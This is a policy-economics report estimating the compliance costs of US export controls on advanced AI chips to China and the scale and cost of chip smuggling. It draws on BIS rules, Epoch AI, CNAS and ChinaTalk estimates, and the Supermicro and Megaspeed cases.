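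Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Congress that new agents would bring in enough fines to cover their cost. BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024 and well above its budget. Fines are irregular, though, and one settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials came to $252 million. Fines are also transfers from violators to the government, so the full cost of the agents' time still counts as an enforcement cost.

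### The paperwork estimate for the H200 rule

The January 2026 rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 to China is a good test of official cost estimates because its requirements are so specific. In the Federal Register, BIS estimates that a licence application takes 29.7 minutes and that the rule will lead to 100 more applications a year. That would be 49.5 hours of work, but BIS reports an increase of 28.3 hours, or about 17 minutes per application, and doesn't explain the difference. If the exporter's staff cost $150 an hour, the two totals come to about $7,400 and $4,200. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a single quarter, so this discrepancy matters much less than the costs BIS left out.

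The standing estimate of 29.7 minutes is for a general application form that exporters use for all kinds of products. An H200 exporter has to do far more. Besides the certificate about US orders, it has to certify that its sales to China won't take up foundry capacity that US customers need. It has to describe the physical security at the buyer's site and how the buyer vets its own users. BIS also wants a list of intended remote users from eight countries and territories, including China, Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer won't pass the weights of models trained on them (the numbers that make up each model) to users BIS doesn't know about.

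Case-by-case review also requires testing by an independent US laboratory. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, and exporters that use that laboratory then lose access to the review until they find another. A careful exporter will probably keep a second laboratory ready. BIS expects a "minimal increase" in paperwork from reporting the results but does not estimate what the tests cost.

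The Paperwork Reduction Act, the law behind these estimates, defines burden broadly enough to include the time firms spend collecting data and setting up systems to supply it, so some of the missing work arguably belongs in the official figure. Testing fees, delay and refused sales fall outside that figure. BIS didn't have to make a wider estimate either. Export control rules are exempt from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and invite comments. That exemption also removed the duty to analyse the rule's effect on small firms, and BIS prepared no such analysis.

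A rough calculation shows which omissions matter most. At $40,000 per chip, $2.4 billion buys 60,000 chips. The table assumes that exporters sell that many under 100 licences. The form-filling hours come from BIS, and BIS's hourly rate is the Congressional Budget Office's $240,000 divided by 1,800 working hours. The other assumptions are guesses.

| Item | Assumption | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the form | 28.3 hours at $150 | $4,245 |
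| Gathering evidence | 200 hours per application at $150 | $3.0 million |
| BIS review | 40 hours per application at $133 | $0.5 million |
| Testing | 1 per cent of chips at $1,000 each | $0.6 million |
| Delay | Two weeks per chip | $36.9 million |

The total is about $41 million, or $684 per chip, and delay accounts for nine tenths of it. In the table, a chip waiting in a warehouse costs 10 per cent of its price a year in tied-up money and another 30 per cent in lost value as better chips arrive. At those rates, each week of delay costs about $300 for a $40,000 chip. Even if gathering the evidence took 1,000 hours per application, it would cost $15 million, less than half as much as the delay. But if a laboratory had to test every chip instead of a sample, testing would cost $60 million and become the largest item.

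The tariff is $10,000 per chip, nearly fifteen times all the other items combined. An exporter that reports a burden of $10,684 per chip may be describing its own accounts correctly, but only $684 of that reflects resources used up.

Waiting time is therefore the first thing to find out, but neither BIS nor Nvidia publishes it. An analyst also has to find out which government is causing the wait. The 600,000 or so H200s in Hong Kong would be worth $24 billion at the same price, and tying up that much money at 10 per cent a year costs about $200 million a month. But those chips were waiting for approval from Beijing, so this isn't a cost of the US control. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill now before Congress, could add to the US share by giving Congress 30 days to block licences for some advanced chips, according to Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. A 30-day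 wait costs about $1,300 per chip if the chips are already built, and much less if the exporter can schedule production around it.

### Customer checks and the size of the firm

Exporters have to check customers in many countries besides China, because a lawfully sold server can later be moved elsewhere. Firms rarely publish what these checks cost. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced several new measures, including a team for national security and global intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A new compliance chief will report to the chief executive and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Nvidia will also send inspectors to customers' sites (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

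None of the three accounts gives a price, but the likely scale can be estimated. A hundred specialists at $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year, or $30 per chip for a company that sells a million chips a year. A distributor that sells 1,000 chips a year and employs two compliance officers at $200,000 each would pay $400 per chip. Fixed costs are highest per chip for small firms, and some of them will stop handling controlled chips. A survey of only the remaining firms will miss the cost to those that left.

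Some of this spending isn't a cost of the controls. Nvidia made its announcement shortly before Congress questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about diversion. A company facing such questions might hire compliance staff to protect its reputation even if no rule required it.

### Lost sales

Companies usually base their case against controls mainly on lost sales. After the April 2025 decision to require licences for the H20, Nvidia told shareholders that it had taken a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips and supply commitments it could no longer use, and that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s in the same quarter. Adding the two figures to get a $7 billion loss would probably count some money twice, because the price of an unshipped chip includes the cost of making it, and the charge may already cover that cost.

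Lost revenue overstates a firm's loss, even when counted only once, because a firm that sells fewer chips also buys fewer from its foundry. If a control stops $2.4 billion of sales by a company with a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product) of 70 per cent, the lost profit is $1.68 billion. If other customers buy four fifths of those chips at the same price, the loss falls to $336 million. Whether they would depends on how scarce the chips are. The supply certificates in the H200 rule make sense only if BIS thinks that sales to China might leave US customers short, and in such a shortage Nvidia could sell most of the refused chips elsewhere.

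For the world as a whole, some of the remaining loss is a transfer. When a Chinese company buys Huawei's chips instead, Huawei earns part of the profit that Nvidia gave up. The rest is a real loss, because the buyer gets a chip it likes less. But the control is meant to make the buyer worse off, so the US government may reasonably leave that loss out of its own accounting.

The industry's argument about the long run is stronger. Profits from China help pay for research, and customers who have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips may not come back when the rules change. Both effects could outlast the control by years, and they won't appear in a single year's accounts. Faisal reports that Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, but Beijing's import restrictions account for an unknown part of that.

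The best independent evidence is a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues on US suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent more than movements in the wider market would explain, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not under controls, and the researchers found no evidence that the business moved to the United States or friendly countries.

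These results support two of industry's claims. The losses were large enough to affect hiring, and firms do over-comply, as commenters on the first chip rule had warned BIS.

The study helps identify the kinds of loss that controls on AI chips might cause, but its $130 billion figure can't be used directly to estimate their size. The figure covers many industries and controls on named Chinese companies, not performance limits on a product. It also combines the losses expected in all future years. If investors expected the same loss every year forever and discounted the future at 10 per cent, it would correspond to about $13 billion a year. Share prices also reflect both lost orders and investors' fears, since a new control may lead them to expect more controls from Washington or retaliation from Beijing. Nvidia, which has often had more orders than it could fill since 2023, was much better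 placed to redirect its products than most of the suppliers in the study.

### A chip registry

A chip registry is a database that lists each advanced chip by serial number, with its owner and location. Owners would have to update it whenever a chip changed hands or moved. Inspectors could then visit a site and compare the machines there with the list.

A registry covering a million exported chips, in 125,000 servers of eight chips each, would cost about $10 million a year, or $10 per chip, under the following assumptions. The database costs $5 million a year, and BIS needs ten people to run it, for $2.4 million at the Congressional Budget Office's rate. Recording each server and updating its entry takes $10 of its owner's time a year, or $1.25 million in all. Inspectors visit 300 randomly chosen servers a year at roughly $5,000 per visit, which adds $1.5 million. The cost per visit assumes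 that an enforcement position costs $450,000 a year, as in BIS's 2027 budget request, and that its holder makes 90 visits a year.

If 1 per cent of the 125,000 servers have gone missing, inspectors who visit a random sample of 300 have a 95 per cent chance of selecting at least one of the missing ones (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This chance hardly depends on the size of the registry, so the cost of the visits stays nearly fixed as sales grow.

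Such a sample usually reveals widespread diversion but often misses a small offender. If all 100 of an operator's servers had disappeared, there would be about a four in five chance that inspectors picked none of them. Catching operators of that size requires many more visits, or other information about where to look, and inspections then soon cost more than the database.

The owners' costs are the most uncertain part of the estimate. Ten dollars per server is plausible for a large data centre that already keeps an inventory, but a small reseller in a country with no such rule might need a lawyer to find out whether it has to register. The registry would also record where the world's most valuable chips are, so BIS or a contractor would have to protect it from thieves and foreign intelligence services. Protecting it well could easily double the $5 million cost of the database.

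### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

Location verification replaces part of an on-site inspection with a remote check. In the signal-based version, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip can't be more than about 100 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because network congestion also causes delay. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to identify the building a chip is in.

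Nearly all of the technical cost is fixed. With $20 million for development, $5 million a year for servers and staff, and a million chips that each run for four years, it comes to $40 per chip. Following up on ambiguous answers costs extra. If 1 per cent of the 125,000 servers need a $5,000 visit each year, that adds $25 per chip over the four years, and at 5 per cent it adds $125. The error rate can therefore affect the total more than the price of the technology does, so an analyst should ask for it first. A fault in the feature that held up finished chips for one week would cost about $300 per chip, several times the $65 total for the feature and visits at the 1 per cent rate. Some foreign buyers may also not want hardware that reports to a US company, and those lost sales should be counted as a cost.

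Industry and its critics disagree about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't answer questions about the conversation.

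Nvidia's later actions make it hard to argue that the basic technology is infeasible. On November 30 it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) must use its location software, Fleet Intelligence. Voltgrid News reports that the tool now covers 100,000 chips and that Nvidia hasn't set a start date for the requirement. The software is free to customers, but they spend time installing it, and Nvidia pays to develop and run it. If Nvidia carries out its plan, a law that required the same thing would add little cost for those customers. Most of the new burden would fall on other chip designers and on buyers whom Nvidia's requirement doesn't cover.

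The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the Act would cost the private sector less than $214 million a year, the threshold above which federal law treats a mandate as large. This estimate covers what firms without a licence requirement would spend answering BIS's requests for information. It excludes the main expense, building and running the security features, because exporters of advanced AI chips already need a licence and the office doesn't count new licence conditions as mandates. There is no official estimate of that expense yet, but an amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June would have the Commerce Department analyse it.

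The Act has broad support in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of its sponsor, Rep. Bill Huizenga. By December 9 the House had added it to its final version of the annual defence policy bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and a bill on chipmaking equipment, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Congress was expected to vote within days, but the Act was not yet law.

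For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would also ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is one generation newer than the H200. BIS already presumes that it will refuse licences for chips above the H200 limits, so the ban would prevent few sales that today's rules allow.

The cost of the Chip Security Act would depend on how the Commerce Department implemented it. As drafted, the Act would let the department accept inspections of facilities, signed statements from companies, or location signals from the chips. A signed statement might take a large data centre a few hours a year. Regular inspections of the 125,000 servers in the example above would cost $625 million a year if each server needed its own visit, at $5,000 per server, but far less if one visit covered a whole data centre.

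## Estimating how many chips are diverted

An analyst needs a rough estimate of how many chips are diverted to read a cost off the evasion curve and to judge what a check is worth. Suppose a new check costs $20 million a year and stops 2 per cent of diverted chips. If evaders divert 50,000 chips a year, the check stops 1,000 of them, at a cost of $20,000 per chip stopped. If they divert 500,000, it stops 10,000, and the cost falls to $2,000 per chip.

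There are no official statistics on diverted chips, so researchers work from court cases, press investigations, sellers' advertisements and customs records. The most detailed public estimate, from Epoch AI, is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were diverted through the end of 2025. Under Epoch's model, there is a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The figure is the average of two estimates, one of chips leaving lawful trade and one of chips on sale inside China. In the model, every diverted chip passes both points, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

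### Working up from known cases

Epoch AI used indictments and press investigations to list twelve alleged cases of diversion from 2024 and 2025. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. About nine tenths of that computing power comes from two cases, one involving servers made by the US company Supermicro (141,000 H100-equivalents) and the other involving chips missing from Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing (111,000 H100-equivalents).

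The Megaspeed figure comes from subtraction. According to press reports that Epoch quotes, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other roughly 50,000 may be in China, in a warehouse, or in a data centre that nobody counted. Megaspeed denies the allegations.

The model first reduces the list to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived. It assumes that about 80 per cent of the reporting is accurate, that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips did. The midpoints of the Supermicro and Megaspeed ranges are 106,000 and 55,000 H100-equivalents, and the smaller cases add about 30,000. The total is 191,000, which falls to 153,000 when multiplied by the 80 per cent accuracy rate.

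The model then divides by the detection rate, the share of diverted chips that authorities or journalists discover. Epoch's median for this rate is 25 per cent, which raises the estimate from 153,000 to 612,000. Epoch's own estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation rather than midpoints. The simulation draws a random value for every uncertain input, calculates a total, and repeats this many times, giving a median of 530,000 and a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

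Epoch's range for the detection rate is 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. Here is what each value does to the midpoint calculation:

| Detection rate | Total diverted to China (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Changing the detection rate alone reproduces almost the whole published interval, so the other inputs matter much less. Yet the detection rate has the weakest evidence behind it. Epoch drew on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It argues that the rate for chips should be higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender exposes that person's earlier shipments. That seems right to me, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

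If 25 per cent of diverted chips have been discovered, the 153,000 H100-equivalents in known cases imply a total of 612,000, with 459,000 still undiscovered. That is equivalent to more than four further operations as large as the Supermicro case, or about eighty the size of the 5,600-chip case on Epoch's list. It would be surprising if four more operations as large as the Supermicro case had escaped all notice, though less so for 2025 than for 2024. BIS held up shipments to the buyer in that case long before prosecutors made the matter public, and other investigations may still be secret.

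Researchers could estimate the detection rate if they had two independent lists of diverted chips with serial numbers. Suppose one list has 10,000 chips that went missing abroad, another has 5,000 seen on sale in China, and 500 appear on both. The first list includes a tenth of the chips on the second, so it probably includes about a tenth of all diverted chips, which would put the total at about 100,000. Nobody can do this yet because press reports and indictments rarely give serial numbers.

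The detection rate can't be used as the interception rate in the break-even formula, because most of the discoveries on Epoch's list came after the chips had left, and Epoch excludes attempts that are known to have failed. Using 25 per cent for p in the earlier example would raise the break-even price from $50,000 to $60,000, even though the evader had received and sold nearly all of those chips. Discovery after delivery belongs in F, the expected penalty. Because Epoch counts only chips that arrived, the number shipped is somewhat higher. If 10 per cent are intercepted, 280,000 arrivals mean that about 311,000 chips were shipped.

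### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people over sales of Supermicro servers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company acting as a front for buyers in China bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. But the department gives a figure for deliveries to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers went there.

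Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips. At the same ratio, $510 million is about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100-equivalents. That is a minimum for a few weeks, so it would be a poor estimate for two years. The indictment alleges that most of the front company's servers ended up in China, so Epoch assumes that at least half did. Still, 29,000 is the only quantity that prosecutors have explicitly placed in China. Using it for this one case instead of 106,000 lowers the midpoint estimate of all diversion from 612,000 to 366,000, because each H100-equivalent on the list adds 3.2 to the total.

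One of the three, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed, but it doesn't show how many servers arrived.

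Epoch's list treated the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases as separate. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), published later, on December 8, alleges that the Supermicro defendants acted partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. If all of the missing Megaspeed chips were also counted in the Supermicro figure, removing the duplicates would lower the midpoint calculation to about 434,000. Complete overlap is unlikely, since Megaspeed reportedly bought mainly from other suppliers. The charges also make it more plausible that Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. If all of them did and none were duplicates, the total would be about 790,000.

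### Counting sellers in China

Selling these chips inside China isn't illegal, and some sellers advertise openly. Epoch AI's second estimate therefore multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Most of its inputs come from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, the CNAS study cited earlier (Grunewald and Fist, 2025).

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that more than 70 distributors were offering such chips, and its reporters contacted 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed the true number could be anywhere from about half to double that, and set a range of 38 to 150. They put each seller's volume at 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. Epoch kept these ranges for 2024. For 2025 it widened the number of sellers to between 20 and 200, because fewer reporters had counted them. It also allowed for larger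 sellers from April to July 2025, when the US government was blocking sales of the H20. The Financial Times had reported almost $400 million in chip sales by a single seller in those months.

A typical draw for 2024 has about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 in total. Epoch assumes that 82 per cent of diverted chips pass through sellers whom reporters could find, and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. Dividing 120,000 by 0.82 gives about 146,000 diverted chips overall.

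A few very large sellers can raise the total well above that. If volumes follow a lognormal distribution, in which most values are modest and a few are huge, Epoch's range implies an average of about 2,700 chips per seller, although the typical seller has only 1,600. The 2024 total is then about 247,000 chips. The seller-based estimate is higher than the case-based one, and has a wider interval, because it is sensitive to these very large sellers. For 2024 and 2025 together, the seller-based estimate has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

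I would question the volume per seller first. When Grunewald and Fist combined the news reports, they got an average of only about 200 chips per seller per year. At that rate, 75 sellers would move 15,000 chips a year, close to the median of 12,500 in the researchers' 2023 forecast. They used 200 as the bottom of their range instead of the middle because reporters had also described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. A few such orders do raise the average a lot, but reporters are more likely to hear about large orders, and a seller looking for customers has a reason to exaggerate.

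Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for individual-chip listings. Applying those averages to every listing gives 98,400 chips. This is weak evidence for a figure well above 15,000. Some listings may be fake, and two sellers may be offering the same chips. Stock also differs from annual sales, since a seller who restocks four times a year sells four times the listed stock.

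### Averaging the two estimates

The combined median of 660,000 is closer to the seller-based median of 700,000 than to the case-based median of 530,000, even though Epoch AI gives the case-based estimate more weight. The combined interval is also narrower than either of the original intervals. Both results occur because Epoch AI averages the random draws rather than the medians.

Suppose each method gives 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million, with equal probability. The median of each is 500,000. Drawing once from each method and averaging the pair produces nine equally likely results:

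- 300,000 and 1 million, once each;
- 400,000, 650,000 and 750,000, twice each;
- 500,000, once.

The middle result is now 650,000. A high draw raises the average more than a low draw lowers it, so most mixed pairs that include a high draw average more than 500,000. Extreme results are now rarer, because the average reaches 1 million only when both methods give 1 million. That happens one time in nine, compared with one in three for either method alone.

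The narrower range is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent, so that they often cancel out. But Epoch's methods share several cases and rely on many of the same journalists. If reporters consistently miss one kind of trade, both estimates will be too low, and averaging them won't correct the error. A more cautious approach is to pick one of the two methods at random in each run. The median would then fall between 530,000 and 700,000, and the interval would be roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million.

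Epoch writes that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000. Its combined estimate supports this, giving only slightly more than a 5 per cent chance of a lower total. The case-based estimate alone gives a chance of about 20 per cent, if its results are lognormal.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a third estimate, 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. ChinaTalk is a publication about Chinese technology and policy. The table converts all three estimates to common units, mostly using Epoch AI's conversion rates, and shows 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

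| Period and unit | Grunewald and Fist (CNAS) | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Uses the CNAS figure | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025, chips | No estimate | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000, from CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
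| Both years, H100-equivalents | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch's medians for each year don't add up to its median for the two years combined, for the same reason that averaging raised the median in the example above.

Most of the apparent gap between 140,000 and 660,000 disappears when the estimates use the same units. The CNAS and Epoch medians for 2024 differ by only 33,000 chips. The estimates differ more in H100-equivalents because they assume different mixes of diverted models. Epoch assumes that about half of the chips diverted in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, a chip with about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. ChinaTalk assumes a smaller Blackwell share. It also counts all 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate for 2024 as H100s, although Epoch interprets about a third of them as older,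 weaker A100s. With Epoch's conversion, ChinaTalk's total would be 415,000.

The CNAS interval for 2024 is extremely wide because Grunewald and Fist allowed for a few very large buyers as well as many small sellers. They assumed 1 to 10 such buyers, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 per cent of them. Together, these buyers would divert between 4,000 and 990,000 chips a year. Grunewald and Fist put the chance that buyers of this kind were operating in 2024 at 20 per cent, and reserved another 5 per cent for the possibility that their whole framework was wrong. If the allegations in the Supermicro case are true, at least one such buyer was active that year.

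The similar medians are weak evidence that any of them is right, because the estimates share sources. ChinaTalk takes its 2024 figure directly from CNAS, and Epoch takes its 2024 seller numbers and most of its volumes per seller from CNAS. For 2025, both rely on the Supermicro indictment and on a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion of chips reached China between April and July. Those two sources may describe some of the same servers, since prosecutors place $510 million of deliveries in the same months. When the indictment became public, ChinaTalk raised its lower bound for 2025, and its median rose from 240,000 to 312,000. An error in the indictment's figures would therefore push both estimates in the same direction.

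ChinaTalk estimated the total computing power available to China at 2.8 million H100-equivalents by adding up the sources of supply, and a colleague working separately reached nearly the same number by estimating how much Chinese AI companies need. But diverted chips make up only 16 per cent of the supply total. Replacing ChinaTalk's estimate of diverted chips (452,000) with Epoch's (660,000) would raise the total to about 3 million, well within ChinaTalk's interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The comparison therefore doesn't show which estimate is more accurate, particularly as ChinaTalk's figure for chips rented abroad could be anywhere from 600,000 to 1.8 million.

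Epoch's estimate of 280,000 chips for 2025 is the most useful figure in the table for the evasion curve, because the curve needs an annual quantity. The cumulative 660,000 combines two years and several types of chip. Epoch also publishes quarterly figures, but they are a poor basis for judging whether a rule change worked. For 2024, Epoch divided its annual total between the quarters according to how many H100s Nvidia had produced. For 2025, it split the year at the dates of the H20 restrictions, so any change at those dates partly reflects Epoch's own assumptions.

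### What trade records show

Customs records describe individual shipments, so they can confirm diversion without an assumed detection rate. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through three other Asian countries to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or about 335 chips at $40,000 each, which is less than a thousandth of Epoch's estimate for 2024 and 2025. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. These 56 can't be added to the 335, because some of them may have arrived in the 50 shipments.

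C4ADS says its counts almost certainly understate the volume, since it included only chips that the documents named. That is surely right, but no one can tell from the records by how much. An investigator might find a few hundred chips in public documents whether the true total were 5,000 or 500,000.

Analysts can look for missing goods without identifying each shipment by using mirror trade statistics, which compare the exporting and importing countries' totals for the same trade. Suppose country A reports $1 billion of AI servers exported to country B. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values usually leave them out, so if those costs add 5 per cent, B should report $1.05 billion. If B reports $900 million, the unexplained gap is $150 million, or 3,750 chips at $40,000 each.

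Most gaps have innocent explanations. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January and fall into the next year's figures. The two countries may put the same server in different product categories, or one may record where the goods were made and the other where they last stopped. A 10 per cent error from these causes would come to $100 million in this example, two thirds of the apparent gap. Customs categories also combine AI servers with ordinary computers, and a diverted shipment that both countries record in the same wrong category creates no gap. Mirror statistics are therefore better for choosing which trade routes to investigate than for estimating a total.

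Company accounts can mislead in a similar way. Grunewald and Fist point out that Singapore made up 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, far more than its AI industry seems to need. But Nvidia states in its annual report that it assigns this revenue by billing address and that nearly all of the products went elsewhere, so the figure can't be converted into a number of diverted chips.

It is more informative to take the number of chips a single company received and subtract those it lawfully resold and those found at its sites. Reporters used this method to calculate that 50,000 chips were missing from Megaspeed. It requires access to the company's sites, because customs statistics don't show how many chips are there.

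### Nvidia's changed position

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. He gave similar assurances for years, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. But on December 3, 2026, he told the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Members of both parties questioned him at the hearing about smuggling and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

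Huang conceded less about Megaspeed. *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) compares the written statements he gave to the House and the Senate two days apart. In the first, he wrote that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. In the second, he wrote only that he had not believed it was doing so. At the hearing, he said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed and was still investigating (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026).

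Jensen Huang's testimony confirms that chips are being diverted, which few researchers still doubted, but it adds little to the estimates of how many. Even if an analyst took it as a reason to treat every report on Epoch's list as accurate, instead of 80 per cent of them, the midpoint estimate would rise only from 612,000 to 765,000. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed and did not get a clear answer, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The Council's analyst Chris McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and its customers to establish how many chips went to each data centre. With that count, analysts could measure the detection rate for large buyers instead of assuming it. They would learn much less about the chips that small resellers handled, because many of those were never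 bound for a known data centre.

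## Estimating what evasion costs per chip

Evaders don't publish their costs, so analysts estimate the cost per diverted chip in one of two ways. They can add up everything an operation has to pay for, but this tends to give too low a figure because it leaves out profit and often risk. They can also work backwards from the price of diverted chips in China, which includes profit, risk and any scarcity rent, and so tends to overstate the cost.

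### Adding up the inputs

Before large-scale diversion was public knowledge, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), which has an appendix on costs. It covers two scenarios for 2025. If evaders placed many small orders, the extra cost would be $4,700 per chip, with a 95 per cent interval from $93 to $410,000. If they placed a few large orders, it would be $580, with an interval from $60 to $10,000. The main inputs are these:

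| Input | Many small orders | A few large orders |
|---|---|---|
| Average salary | $32,000 a year | $26,000 to $32,000 a year |
| Offices, administration and legal fees | $76,000 a year per country | $130,000 a year per business |
| Hosting and other computer hardware | None | $940,000 a year per business |
| Shipping | $0.20 per chip | $0.50 per chip |

Grunewald and Aird write that these assumptions are "based mostly on our intuitions" and that they spent much less time on costs than on volumes. They based the salaries on what a software engineer earns in Vietnam.

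Nearly all of these costs are fixed, so the cost per chip depends mainly on how many chips an operation handles. Seven workers and one office cost $300,000 a year at the small-order rates. That is about $4,700 per chip at 64 chips a year, $600 at 500 and $60 at 5,000. The IAPS estimate of annual volume in this scenario ranges from 10 to 190,000 chips, which largely explains why the cost interval is so wide.

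The large-order figure is calculated the same way. An operation with 24 workers would cost about $1.75 million a year, more than half of it for hosting and hardware. Spread over 3,000 chips, that is about $580 each. Epoch AI's list of cases includes much larger alleged diversions, of 50,000 and 80,000 chips. Even if the annual cost were ten times as high, an operation that moved 40,000 chips a year would pay only about $440 per chip.

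The upper ends of the intervals describe operations that would probably never start. Nobody would spend $410,000 to obtain a $35,000 chip if a cheaper alternative existed, so the evaders who stay in business are likely to have low costs.

The list omits commissions for intermediaries, interest on the money tied up in chips, the cost of lost shipments and compensation for the risk of prison. Grunewald and Aird's figures therefore correspond to the operating cost, c, in the break-even formula, and probably to only part of it.

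A fixed dollar cost also matters less as chips become more expensive. Grunewald and Aird calculate that $4,700 would add 47 per cent to the cost of a $10,000 A100 but only 14 per cent to that of a $35,000 H100.

### Working back from the 2025 price

In China, a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips cost about $489,000, roughly 50 per cent more than similar products in the United States, according to a July 2025 Financial Times report cited in PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth*. This implies a US price of about $326,000. The price per chip was therefore about $61,100 in China and $40,750 in the United States, a premium of about $20,400.

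The break-even formula, solved for the interception rate, is:

p = 1 − (P + c + F) / V

With $4,700 of operating cost and no expected penalty, p = 1 − $45,450 / $61,125, or about 26 per cent. This is the rate at which sellers would break even at that price. If they made a profit or had costs that the calculation omits, the true rate was lower. Lowering the operating cost to $580 raises the result to 32 per cent.

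The $489,000 price was also the top of a range. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in USD1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* reports a going rate of 3 to 3.5 million yuan, or about $420,000 to $490,000. At the bottom of that range, with the same US price, the premium was only about $11,600 per chip and the implied interception rate was 13 per cent.

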